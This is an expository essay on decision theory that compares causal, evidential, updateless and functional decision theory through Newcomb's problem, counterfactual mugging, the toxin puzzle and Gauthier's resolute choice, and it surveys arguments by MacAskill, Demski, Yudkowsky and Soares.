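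Chappell has a more general reason for separating the two assessments. A demon might torture everyone whose reasoning is above some minimum standard, or reward people for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument. People would then benefit from becoming worse reasoners, but the bad argument would still be bad. Defenders of UDT reply that their theory is meant for situations in which other agents respond to what an agent would do, not to how it decides. This excludes the demon cases but not Joe's, since Tom cares only about whether Joe would shine the shoes.

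In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that a theory must specify whether it assesses acts, characters, motives, dispositions or rules. Some moral philosophers judge sets of rules by their consequences, and then judge an act by whether it conforms to the best rules. On their view, the right act may have worse consequences than an available alternative. UDT similarly judges policies by their consequences, and acts by whether they conform to the best policy. MacAskill also distinguishes the standard for success from the method of achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmate, but plays better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. An agent could likewise accept CDT as the standard for acts while training itself to ignore blackmailers.

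This allows MacAskill to call the disposition to pay the driver good and the act of paying her irrational. It does not explain why the disposition to pay Omega is good after the coin has landed. Given what the agent now knows, that disposition is worth −$100, just like the act. It is worth $4,950 only given the beliefs the agent held before the toss. An agent that assesses dispositions instead of acts must also decide which beliefs to use, and it can still refuse Omega if it uses its current ones.

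### Keeping faith with an earlier self

The essay that proposed "commitment theory" suggests that an agent pays Omega in order to cooperate with its past self. It invites readers to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, including in situations they haven't thought of. It compares this to deciding at night to get up early, which can get someone out of bed in the morning even though he would rather stay there.

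People do seem able to make commitments of this kind, and those who make one today will still have it when they meet a predictor tomorrow. It is harder to see why an agent should feel bound for the sake of a past self that never asked for anything. Even someone who has made a promise to himself can usually release himself from it. A man who resolved to get up at six may decide at six that the resolution was silly, and he has wronged nobody. If he does owe his earlier self something, anyone who compares the case to cooperation needs to explain what it is.

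*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes ways an agent that didn't start out following UDT could come to act as if it did. One is to make a general commitment, but which deals the agent has reason to include depends on the theory it starts from. Suppose Omega examined the agent last week and has since tossed a coin, but the agent doesn't know how it landed. A follower of CDT has no reason to include this deal in a commitment made today, because the commitment can't affect last week's examination. A follower of EDT may include it, because committing today is evidence that Omega found last week that the agent would pay. Neither has a reason to include the deal if they already know that the coin landed tails.

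An agent might also pay because it cares about what happens to its counterpart on heads, even though that counterpart doesn't exist. Its present values then give it a reason to pay, just as pride gives a blackmail victim a reason to refuse. This reason applies only to agents that have such values.

Or the agent might suspect that it is a simulation Omega is running to make its forecast. If so, the real coin landed heads, and paying will bring the real agent $10,000. An agent that wants the real agent to have the money should then pay if it thinks it has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being the simulation. But the simulated agent has been falsely told that the coin landed tails, and Nesov stipulated that Omega is completely honest, so this reason for paying applies to a slightly different problem.

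### What would you build?

You can also argue for the policy-based view by imagining that you are designing the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has read its source code, and can predict it perfectly, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the program and the researcher at least $150 million each. The researcher can release the virus and demand $100 million to stop it, but will do so only if the program is almost certain to pay.

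A program that follows CDT or EDT pays the researcher, just as it would pay the ransomware gang, because the virus is already out when the program decides, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But before either program starts trading, a designer who compares it with one that refuses will choose the one that refuses, because the researcher would leave that program alone.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another trap that catches EDT but not CDT. The trading program assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

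A program that follows EDT pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But its payment can't prevent one. The designer can compare the average losses:

Program that pays = 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Program that refuses = 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Followers of CDT refuse here, so they do badly only in the virus case, while followers of EDT do badly in both cases. A designer who compares whole programs does well in both.

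The designer's answer also depends on what he can still change. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical programs that will play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. A designer writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate, but one who can rewrite only one copy after the copying should make that copy defect.

In a comment on Dai's post, a reader proposed that an agent should "do what my creator would want me to do". Ideally, the creator would have written a giant table with the best response to every input, so the agent tries to work out what that table would have contained. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. In Omega's game, the table's entry would be "pay", as long as the creator wrote it before learning how the coin would land.

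An agent that already exists can object that it did not design itself. Barnett separates the question of which theory to program into a machine from the question of which theory is correct. Some objections apply to only one of these questions. A designer may ignore Omega on the grounds that no machine will ever meet it, but someone who wants a complete theory of rational choice can't dismiss a problem just because it is unlikely.

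Demski thinks the argument also applies to existing agents, because anyone who reflects on how to make decisions is helping to design their future self. He prefers ways of reasoning that will later agree with his present judgement about such cases, and UDT is one of them. Leong replied that this covers deals an agent might meet in the future, whereas he was asking about one the agent already faces. Demski partly conceded this, saying that an agent that had never had a chance to learn about such deals might reasonably refuse one, or even several, but should not go on refusing forever.

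The designer's argument is therefore strongest for machines that nobody has switched on yet and for people who have time to reflect before they meet a predictor. If an agent has never considered the matter and has already seen the coin land tails, the argument shows only what kind of agent someone else should have built.

### How far back does the standpoint lie?

A designer who knew that the coin would land tails would build a machine that refuses to pay. Which policy is best "from before" therefore depends on how much the agent or its designer knew at that time. For example, suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if the digit had been odd.

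An agent that hasn't looked up the trillionth digit might reasonably give odd and even a probability of 0.5 each. A commitment to pay is then worth $4,950, as with the coin. But if the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, it learns that the digit, unlike the coin, could never have come out the other way. A UDT agent that still judges by its original uncertainty will pay, even though it now knows that Omega could never have rewarded it.

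Demski remarks that refusing seems sensible if Omega uses the first digit of pi, which is 3. Refusing is compatible with UDT if the agent's prior already includes that fact. As with the coin, paying is the better policy only if the prior gives an even digit more than about a 1 per cent chance, and nobody who knows what pi is would give it that much.

There is no obvious place to draw the line between the first digit and the trillionth. A child may not know the fifth digit, while some adults have memorised a hundred. If the agent can calculate, further thought may even harm it, because an agent that updates on the answer before committing will turn down a bet it would have welcomed a minute earlier.

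Relying on what an earlier self would have chosen has other problems. Someone who has left a strict religion might, at the age of ten, have committed herself to obeying it for ever, and few people would want her to keep that commitment now. There may also never have been anyone whose beliefs favoured paying Omega. Such a person would have to know what Omega does but not how the coin landed, and Omega tells the agent both at once.

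*Embedded Agency* says that such a standpoint makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised agent can do this because its prior already covers every possibility, but a person or a real machine has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that nobody knows how to choose the prior for such agents, or whether they should ignore mathematical facts they knew from the beginning.

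A reader of that essay suggested replacing the single standpoint with negotiation between hypothetical agents. One agent knows that a digit of pi is odd, another believes it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first has no reason to bargain directly with the second, which is mistaken. But the third has to take both possibilities seriously, and the first may want to cooperate with it. The proposal describes how they might reach an agreement, but the first agent still needs a reason to care about the position of someone who knows less.

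Suppose two firms each build a machine that follows UDT exactly. One firm stores the first thousand digits of pi in its machine's memory before switching it on, and the other lets its machine calculate them. Omega then asks both machines for $100 because the hundredth digit is odd. The machine with the stored digits refuses and the other pays, and each has chosen the best policy by its own prior.

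## In what sense is a predictable agent like a calculator?

Before it asks for the money, Omega can work out both machines' answers by doing the calculation each will do. People can predict an ordinary calculator's answer in the same way. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the example of 34 + 42. Anyone who knows addition can predict that a calculator will show 76. The prediction and the display agree because both are answers to the same sum, and neither causes the other.

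Yudkowsky and Soares think that the predictor and the agent in Newcomb's problem agree for the same reason that two calculators do. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, like addition but far more complicated. Its inputs are the agent's beliefs, goals and observations, and its output is a choice. A good predictor has a model of this function and uses it to work out what the agent will choose. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

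Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on the calculator's output. But subjunctive dependence doesn't require contact or a shared history. A calculator built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves would also give 76. A coincidence doesn't involve subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

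The match can also be imperfect. A cosmic ray might make one calculator show the wrong number, but someone who sees 76 on the first can still be fairly sure that the second will show 76 too. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time is like a calculator that occasionally goes wrong.

### The rule of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) puts this kind of dependence where CDT puts causation. Yudkowsky and Soares write both rules with an operator called "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. "Do" sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, changes everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone. If V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value, the rules are:

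CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(my physical act = a))

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(the output of my decision function = a))

In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the physical act to the closed box, so a follower of CDT treats the box's contents as fixed and finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A follower of FDT starts from its decision function, which has arrows to its own act and to the predictor's forecast, and another arrow leads from the forecast to the closed box. It first supposes that the function gives "one box". The predictor has then probably forecast this, so the closed box is 99 per cent likely to be full, and taking it alone is worth $990,000. Next it supposes that the function gives "both boxes". The closed box is then 99 per cent likely to be empty, and taking both is worth $11,000, so the follower of FDT takes one box.

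A follower of EDT gets the same two figures, but EDT and FDT differ when a correlation does not come from a calculation. In Topper's example, a gene causes both a taste for coffee and cancer. A simple follower of EDT gives up coffee, because drinking it would be evidence of having the gene. A follower of FDT drinks it, because the gene does not depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares, who discuss a similar case about smoking, point out that even a follower of CDT treats such cases differently from Newcomb's problem. It would commit in advance to one-boxing but see no point in committing not to smoke.

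An agent that knows it follows FDT can be almost certain that the closed box is full and still have reason to take only that box. To work out what would happen if it took both, it has to suppose that its function gave a different output, which the predictor would also have foreseen.

The same reasoning applies if the boxes are glass and the agent can see the money. The agent chooses the output that its function gives *on seeing a full box*, and the forecast depends on that output, so the agent takes one box without having had to commit to it beforehand. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, though they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.

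*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Levinstein and Soares published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, is the peer-reviewed defence of FDT. Its slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In one of its cases, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already chosen whether to go to Damascus or Aleppo, based on a perfect forecast of where the man will be. The man values his life at $1,000. He can spend tomorrow in either city for free, or pay $1 to choose by flipping a truly random coin, which Death can't predict.

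Without the coin, the man is certain to die. With it, he has an even chance of living, which is worth $500, or $499 after paying $1 for the coin, so a follower of FDT buys it. A follower of CDT reasons, as he did about the seller's two boxes, that at least one city offers an even chance or better, worth $500 or more, so buying the coin would waste a dollar. The coin is valuable because Death cannot calculate how it will land. If the man picked a city by a haphazard method in his own head, Death would work through the same method and meet him there.

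### How much of a person does the predictor compute?

When two psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, Levinstein and Soares say that each controls the algorithm the other uses, because it is the same algorithm. This sounds as if one twin could reach into the other's room. A more modest description is that a person is a longer calculation, and the predictor has examined only part of it. Someone can work out 34 + 42 without working out the whole tax return that includes that sum. Similarly, the dealer can know that the car buyer will walk away from $8,400 without knowing what she will have for lunch.

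On this description, a short calculation within the buyer determines both the dealer's forecast and her refusal. The buyer as a whole, with her memories and moods, does not control the forecast. Twins don't control each other either, but both do the same short calculation, and its result settles what each of them does. Likewise, the dealer did the buyer's calculation before he named his price, and she does it afterwards, so nothing has to travel back in time.

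However, the short calculation must be what determines her decision. If a headache or a sudden liking for the dealer could make her pay, a dealer who ignored such things would sometimes predict her wrongly. An agent still hesitating between CDT and FDT may be swayed by whichever argument it read last. A predictor would have to account for that agent's recent reading, and perhaps its mood, so it would need to model something much closer to the whole agent.

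The predictor doesn't have to run a copy of the agent. Levinstein and Soares allow that Death may just look up the man's location in an appointment book. As long as the book is reliable, they think its entry depends on the man's decision function. But they deny that a prediction based on eye colour depends on the agent's decision function, even if 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The natural explanation is that the book's entry would have been different if the man's function had given a different output, whereas an agent's eye colour would have been the same. But to apply that test, we already have to know what would have been different, which we were supposed to learn from the idea of subjunctive dependence.

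### MacAskill's two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that there may be no fact about whether two things compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. If you enter 34 + 42, the ordinary calculator shows 76 and the foreign one shows −76.

If a minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two calculators compute different functions. But if people there write −76 for the number we write as 76, both machines add. MacAskill thinks that nothing inside the machines can settle which description is right, because they are only physical processes, and what they compute depends on how we interpret them. The same would be true of the agent and the predictor. A follower of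 FDT should take one box if we interpret the predictor as having run the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if we don't.

He adds that on most accounts of physical computation, a single process can compute many things at once. Some process in the United States economy might have the same structure as the agent's decision function. If so, an agent that supposed its function gave a different output would also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

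A defender of FDT can reply that the two calculators are equivalent under relabelling. Let f be the function that the ordinary calculator computes, g the function that the foreign one computes, and φ a rule that reverses the sign of an answer. Then for every sum x,

g(x) = φ(f(x))

Because φ can be reversed, anyone who knows one machine's answer can work out the other's, whatever the minus sign means to the machines' builders. Similarly, a predictor might record one-boxing as "0" or as "1". The agent only needs to know whether the note corresponds to a full box.

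This deals with the minus signs, but relabelling can also match things that are unrelated. If a thermostat is on while an agent takes one box, someone could always say that "on" means "one box". That match doesn't count, because it covers only one case and the labels were chosen after seeing the result. With the calculators, once we have fixed φ, it also works for sums we have not tried yet.

A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested instead that subjunctive dependence exists "in the map, and not the territory". An agent would then need only a useful description of how the forecast varies with its choice, not a fact about which algorithm the predictor runs. But two agents could describe the same predictor differently, and a defender of this view would still have to explain what makes one description better than the other.

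### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in 2026, is an attempt to explain this without defining when two algorithms are the same. Under this proposal, an agent counts a link between its decision and something else only if it can find the link, check it and gain by acting on it. The agent decides in four steps.

First, it works out what CDT recommends and how much that is worth, and takes this as its default. Second, it searches for parts of the world that probably match its own way of deciding under some relabelling. Third, it finds the best policy for each match, assuming that the matching process follows whichever policy it chooses. It allows for the chance that the match is an illusion, in which case the rest of the world stays as CDT assumes. Finally, it adopts the best of these policies if that beats the default, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

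The search uses ordinary methods for telling whether two things compute the same function. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest matches to recognise. Two chess programs with different code may also match, if they always choose the same move. When an agent can't look inside a process, it can try many different inputs and look for one where the match fails. A match can also be partial. Two negotiators might respond alike only to insulting offers, which is enough if they face an insulting offer.

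Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem expects the closed box to be empty if it follows CDT, so its default is worth $1,000. It is 90 per cent sure that the predictor has simulated it. One-boxing brings $1,000,000 if the agent was simulated and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and the agent adopts it. If the predictor tests for a gene instead, the agent can find no way for its policy to set the gene, so it keeps to the default and takes both boxes. Nobody has found a match that would let a person steer the United States economy by choosing between boxes, so the agent ignores that possibility too.

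The comparison with the default needs care. Suppose the agent has used this method for years, knows that it one-boxes, and therefore believes that the closed box is already full. By CDT's reckoning, taking both is now worth $1,001,000. One-boxing is worth only $1,000,000, so the default wins and the agent takes both boxes. To avoid this, it must value the default in the same way as the alternative. If it takes both, there is a 90 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw this and left it with $1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that the box is full anyway:

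Value of taking both = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxing is then clearly better.

Pragmatic FDT would also fail against a predictor that rewards agents for taking their second-best option, because that predictor would never reward the option an agent ranked first. It also gives up something FDT was meant to provide, because its advice depends on what the agent can discover about the predictor. Suppose two agents face the same simulator and only one is clever enough to discover the simulation. Under pragmatic FDT, the clever one should take one box and the other should take both. That is sensible advice for agents with limited abilities, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question about which choice is correct given how the predictor really works.

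### What if 34 + 42 were 77?

A follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if its decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. But a function can't give two different outputs for the same inputs, just as 34 + 42 can't be both 76 and 77. The agent therefore has to suppose something logically impossible, and philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*.

Taken literally, such a supposition is no help to someone choosing between boxes. If 34 + 42 were 77 as well as 76, then 77 would equal 76, and subtracting 76 from both would make 1 equal to 0. Multiplying both sides by a million would then mean that a box holding $1,000,000 holds nothing. MacAskill says that if one truth of arithmetic failed, either every statement would follow in this way or mathematics as a whole would be different. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines a world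 without atoms, which is too different from ours to guide the choice. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help either, because it divides by the probability of the supposition, and a logical falsehood has probability zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they regard it as a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may well be true, in which case it couldn't be false. An agent needs to know only how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own function gave a different output, so it doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition.

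The comparison with mathematicians works for an agent that is still thinking, which doesn't yet know what it will choose, just as they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. But an FDT agent that has met Newcomb's problem before already knows that it will take one box. It still has to consider taking both, and it can't treat whether it will do so as an open mathematical question.

The agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different function, one that gives "both boxes". Using a different function is possible. But the predictor examined the agent's real function, so the agent would also have to suppose that the predictor's model of that function behaved like the different one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this leads back to the original problem.

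Like Topper, they also argue that CDT is no better off, because an agent in a deterministic world can physically do only one thing, and a follower of CDT still has to imagine the others. Every theory of choice does have to consider things that will not happen, but the two difficulties aren't equal. A different physical act involves no contradiction, and Pearl has explained how to learn from observation and experiment what an act would cause. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and Levinstein and Soares add that the theory also needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are. The gap does no harm in the standard cases, because the story specifies what depends on what, but an agent that met a real predictor would have to work this out itself.

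### Does being computable remove the choice?

An agent still has reason to deliberate even if a predictor can calculate what it will do. The answer to 34 + 42 was 76 before anyone switched the calculator on, but the calculator shows 76 only because its circuits do the addition. Similarly, the agent makes its choice only because it deliberates. The predictor forecasts one-boxing because it has worked through the agent's reasons for one-boxing, and it would have made a different forecast if the agent had lacked those reasons.

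The comparison with a calculator gives an agent no reason to stop deliberating or to refuse to reconsider. If an agent decides that thinking is pointless because the prediction already exists, and so takes both boxes, a good predictor will have anticipated that reasoning too and left the closed box empty.

Levinstein and Soares hold that the agent is still free to choose between its options, because its choice responds to reasons. If the open box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000, the same agent would take both boxes after the same sort of calculation. In a deterministic world, a follower of CDT has no more freedom than this, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that worries about control can't count against FDT without also counting against CDT.

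One reader of the LessWrong essay asked about the halting problem, the proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Another replied that this does not apply to an agent that must decide within a limited time, even a million years, because a predictor with a fast enough computer can run the agent's calculation until the time is up.

Unlike calculators, people can react to a forecast of their own behaviour. A calculator with "77" written on its case still shows 76, but if you tell someone that she will take both boxes, she may take one to prove you wrong. As with the glass boxes, a predictor can handle this by forecasting only what she would do if told a particular thing. Her contrariness doesn't make her impossible to compute, since a one-line program can also do the opposite of whatever it reads.

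## Is following a fixed policy the same as valuing a consistent conclusion?

A calculator shows 76 every time someone enters 34 + 42. A careful bookkeeper who works out the sum from scratch every time also gets 76. She is just as predictable, but she could notice if someone had given her the wrong figures.

Both kinds of agent can be reliable. A *calculator-like agent* applies a rule it already has without reconsidering what to do when the situation arises. A *consistency-valuing agent* thinks the question through again each time, but treats agreement with the judgement it made in advance as a sign that it is reasoning well.

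### Two people who pay Omega

Suppose Ruth and Colin have both thought about deals like counterfactual mugging, though neither expects to be offered one. Both worked out that a policy of paying $100 on tails is worth $4,950 on average before the toss. Ruth adopted the rule "if Omega asks for $100, pay" and trained herself to obey it, while Colin adopted no rule.

Omega then tells each of them that the coin has landed tails. Ruth sees that her rule applies and pays. Colin reconsiders from the beginning. He notices that he will lose $100 and get nothing back, and asks whether he has learned anything that shows his earlier judgement was wrong. He has learned that the coin landed tails, but his earlier judgement was already about what to do in that case, so he pays too. Omega foresaw both payments and would have given either of them $10,000 on heads.

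Now suppose they had both misunderstood the deal, and the prize on heads is only $10. Omega explains this when it asks for the money. A policy of paying is then worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10 = −$45

Ruth's rule mentions only Omega and the $100, so she pays. Colin sees that his earlier judgement depended on a prize that doesn't exist, so he refuses. He would also have refused in advance if he had known the real terms.

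Ruth could have avoided this with a better rule, such as "pay if the prize is more than $100". If she had a complete and correct table of responses to everything she might observe, as UDT requires, she would never need to think again. The two kinds of agent act differently only when the rule has a gap or a mistake, or when the fresh reasoning is wrong.

Reasoning afresh about each decision can be expensive when it goes wrong. Suppose Colin is the traveller in the desert, and there is a 1 per cent chance that he would talk himself out of paying once he reached town. A driver who predicts perfectly leaves him behind in those cases, so he loses an average of 0.01 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $9,990 compared with always paying. Ruth, who has a rule of paying drivers, gets the lift every time. Colin's habit of reconsidering is worth having only if it saves him more than $9,990 on average by catching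 bad rules.

### Why prefer reasoning that agrees with you?

Abram Demski defends an attitude much like Colin's in his answer to Chris Leong, who had asked why an agent should be bound by a commitment it never made. It seems right to Demski now that he should pay, so he counts it in favour of a way of reasoning if it would lead him to pay when the time came. He doesn't claim that thinking about Omega in advance creates a commitment.

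Demski expects that if he reconsidered when Omega actually asked for the money, he would reach the wrong answer, because he would be relying on principles he already thinks are mistaken. One candidate is the principle that only outcomes that can still happen should count. Similarly, a bookkeeper who knows that she adds badly when she is tired has no reason to prefer her midnight total to her noon one.

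Taken alone, this argument would justify any stubborn person, such as a believer in a flat earth who rejects every way of thinking that might change his mind. Demski therefore says that he prefers reasoning that leads him to pay Omega because it has the higher expected utility, judged from now, and not because it preserves his present beliefs. He accepts that bad consequences may be no reason to reject a belief about the world, but thinks they can be a reason to reject a way of making decisions, because the point of making decisions is to get good results. On this account, consistency has no value apart from expected utility, so Colin gives up nothing by changing his answer when the prize turns out to be $10.

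The argument depends on whether the agent uses its future or present expectations. A follower of EDT will favour EDT if it compares ways of deciding by what it will know in each future situation, and UDT if it compares them by what it expects now. Demski thinks the first comparison is circular because EDT is being judged by its own standard, and almost any theory could pass such a test.

Leong agreed that it counts against a theory if its followers would want to bind themselves now against what they would choose later. He doubted that this objection was decisive. He thought it might persuade someone to give up $100, but perhaps not to let himself be tortured.

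Demski says that much of the argument fails for agents with limited reasoning. Colin could ignore the news that the coin had landed tails because he had already considered what to do in that case. A real agent can't consider every possibility in advance, and it is still learning how to reason. When it changes its mind, it can't always tell whether it has become wiser or fallen for a bad argument. Demski still thinks that paying Omega is right, for something like the reasons he gave, but these difficulties made him pessimistic about theories like UDT.

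### Decisions that work against each other

In a 2026 essay, Demski gives another argument, which doesn't require the agent to have thought about the deal beforehand. MacAskill and others suggest that UDT and the standard theories may not really disagree, because UDT evaluates policies and the others evaluate acts. Demski replies that an agent is more than a series of separate choices. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. We recognise such animals as agents because their many parts serve shared purposes. An agent's decisions are also parts of it, so good advice shouldn't make them work against each other.

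One way to make this exact is to ask whether switching to another policy would be a Pareto improvement, meaning better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's decisions and worse from the standpoint of none. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from always refusing to always paying gains $9,900 however the coin lands. The switch is better from both standpoints, so an agent that always refuses is working against itself.

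In the original counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent makes a decision only on tails, and given what it knows then, it would rather keep its $100. Even if we also consider its interests on heads, switching to paying isn't a Pareto improvement, because it makes the agent better off on heads but worse off on tails. The no-conflict argument therefore supports paying Omega only if the agent has some goal that covers both outcomes, such as maximising its average wealth across them.

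Demski allows for agents without such a purpose. In a sketch he says he hasn't fully worked out, an agent can be uncertain about both the facts and what it cares about. It might care only about its wealth in the real world, and so not know which outcome matters until it sees the coin. It could then refuse Omega without conflict between its decisions.

A defender of the act-based view can also object that these arguments beg the question. In an online discussion of updatelessness, one participant called a theory stable if its followers never need commitments, meaning they would act the same way whether or not they could bind themselves. Another replied that this sounded question-begging and asked whether instability was really a fault. If followers of CDT sometimes do better by binding themselves, that may show only that commitments are useful.

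A follower of CDT can also claim to be consistent. Before the toss, he believes it would be good to bind himself to pay. He also believes that if he isn't bound and the coin lands tails, refusing will be the rational act. After the coin lands tails, he still believes both. Colin wants his later act to match what he wanted beforehand, whereas the follower of CDT wants only his judgement of which act is rational to stay the same.

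Demski thinks that a follower of CDT who takes this line should at least regret it and wish he could reason differently. If the follower says he can't, Demski suspects that his belief in CDT is what stops him, because anyone who came to think that paying was right would find it easy to pay. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that paying is right. Demski adds that highly capable agents would change themselves so that they paid, which makes their way of deciding worth studying whatever we call it. A defender of the act-based view could agree and still call the payment irrational.

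### The toxin puzzle

When Colin thinks about Omega in advance, he can expect that he will still see a reason to pay when the time comes. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you can't expect to see a reason to follow through. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have this intention. You will have the money hours before you are due to drink, and you may keep it even if you then change your mind.

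Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink at midnight | +$990,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| You don't intend to drink at midnight | −$10,000 | $0 |

You can't get the money by planning to collect it and then pour the toxin away, because the scanner will find no intention to drink. You would gladly drink the toxin if that would earn you the million, but by tomorrow afternoon drinking can't earn you anything.

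The contract also stops you from getting round this by signing an agreement to forfeit your fortune if you don't drink, hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or arranging to forget the terms. A promise to yourself would help only if you were one of the few people who never release themselves from such promises. Nobody has received the offer before, so there is no record of winners who drank. You therefore can't treat drinking as evidence that you have been paid, the way a follower of EDT treats taking one box as evidence that it contains the money.

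Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, because he thinks an intention is a disposition to act and has to rest on reasons for the act. If intending were like giving yourself an order, you could watch the clock and give the order at midnight. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Kavka thinks our reasons for acting limit our intentions much as our evidence limits our beliefs. You couldn't make yourself believe that the moon was made of cheese, even if someone offered to pay you for believing it.

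The driver in the desert predicts what the traveller will do in town, whereas the scanner detects only what you intend at midnight. If at midnight you sincerely intended to drink the toxin, and then changed your mind at breakfast, you would keep the whole million. You couldn't plan to do this, but it could happen. If the driver predicts perfectly, no traveller reaches town and then keeps his $1,000. Drinking the toxin is therefore harder to defend than paying the driver.

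According to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers usually think the toxin puzzle reveals a limit on which intentions we can form by deliberating, but they disagree about what the limit is. *On the Rationalist* argues that there are only three ways to show that you can win the money: show that you can form the intention, that you can drink the toxin, or that drinking it is rational.

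Ruth would drink if she had a rule of doing whatever she had signed up for. But on Kavka's account, the scanner might not find an intention in her at midnight, because she has a rule for drinking but may have no reason to drink. Colin will reconsider tomorrow afternoon, so he can intend to drink only if he expects to find a reason then. His best reason will be that he judged, the night before, that being someone who drinks was worth $990,000.

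### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks such a judgement can be enough. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. A person who pursues this aim by choosing, each time, whichever act makes her life go best can't intend to drink the toxin, so she never gets the million. She would get it, and be ill for a day, if she instead kept to plans that she did well to adopt. Gauthier concludes that the rational way to deliberate is the one that makes one's life go best, and that a rational act is one that this way of deliberating supports.

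The philosopher Edward McClennen reached much the same conclusion with his theory of resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), both he and Gauthier hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin is rationally required to drink it. If they are right, people need fewer contracts and other ways to bind themselves.

Gauthier doesn't ask people to carry out every plan they make. MacIntosh (2022) lists his conditions. It is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. And it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects that doing so will leave one's life worse than if one had never had the intention. This second condition separates the standard cases:

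| Case | Result of carrying out the intention | Result if one had never had it | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after the money arrives | +$990,000 | $0 | Drinking |
| Perfect driver, once in town | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Paying |
| Omega, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refusing only |
| Ransomware gang that attacks a refuser by mistake | −$1,000,000 | −$100,000 | Paying the ransom only |

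An agent that meets Gauthier's condition therefore pays the driver, refuses Omega and gives in to the gang. Gauthier's defence of keeping to a plan is much narrower than UDT, and it doesn't support paying Omega or refusing the gang, the two policies that are hardest to defend after the event.

Parfit (2001) explains that Gauthier once held a broader view, on which it could be rational to ignore a threat because of a useful disposition, even when the agent knew that ignoring it would be fatal. Chappell's story about Joe, whose pill makes him ignore Tom's bomb, is based on Parfit's example. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Joe loses that reason when Tom makes the fatal threat.

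Suppose a car buyer's habit of refusing unfavourable deals has saved her $400 on each of 200 cars, or $80,000 in all, and refusing her last dealer would cost her $600. On Gauthier's revised view, it is rational for her to walk away because the habit has clearly made her life go better, even though she would keep the $80,000 either way.

This complaint is usually called *rule worship*, a phrase the philosopher J. J. C. Smart used against moral theories that judge acts by rules. It means keeping a rule merely because doing so usually does good, even when one can see that breaking it would do more good. Gauthier can answer that people who break their rules whenever they would benefit from it can't win the billionaire's money. His critics can agree that such people do worse in the toxin case, since they deny only that this gives anyone a reason to drink the toxin.

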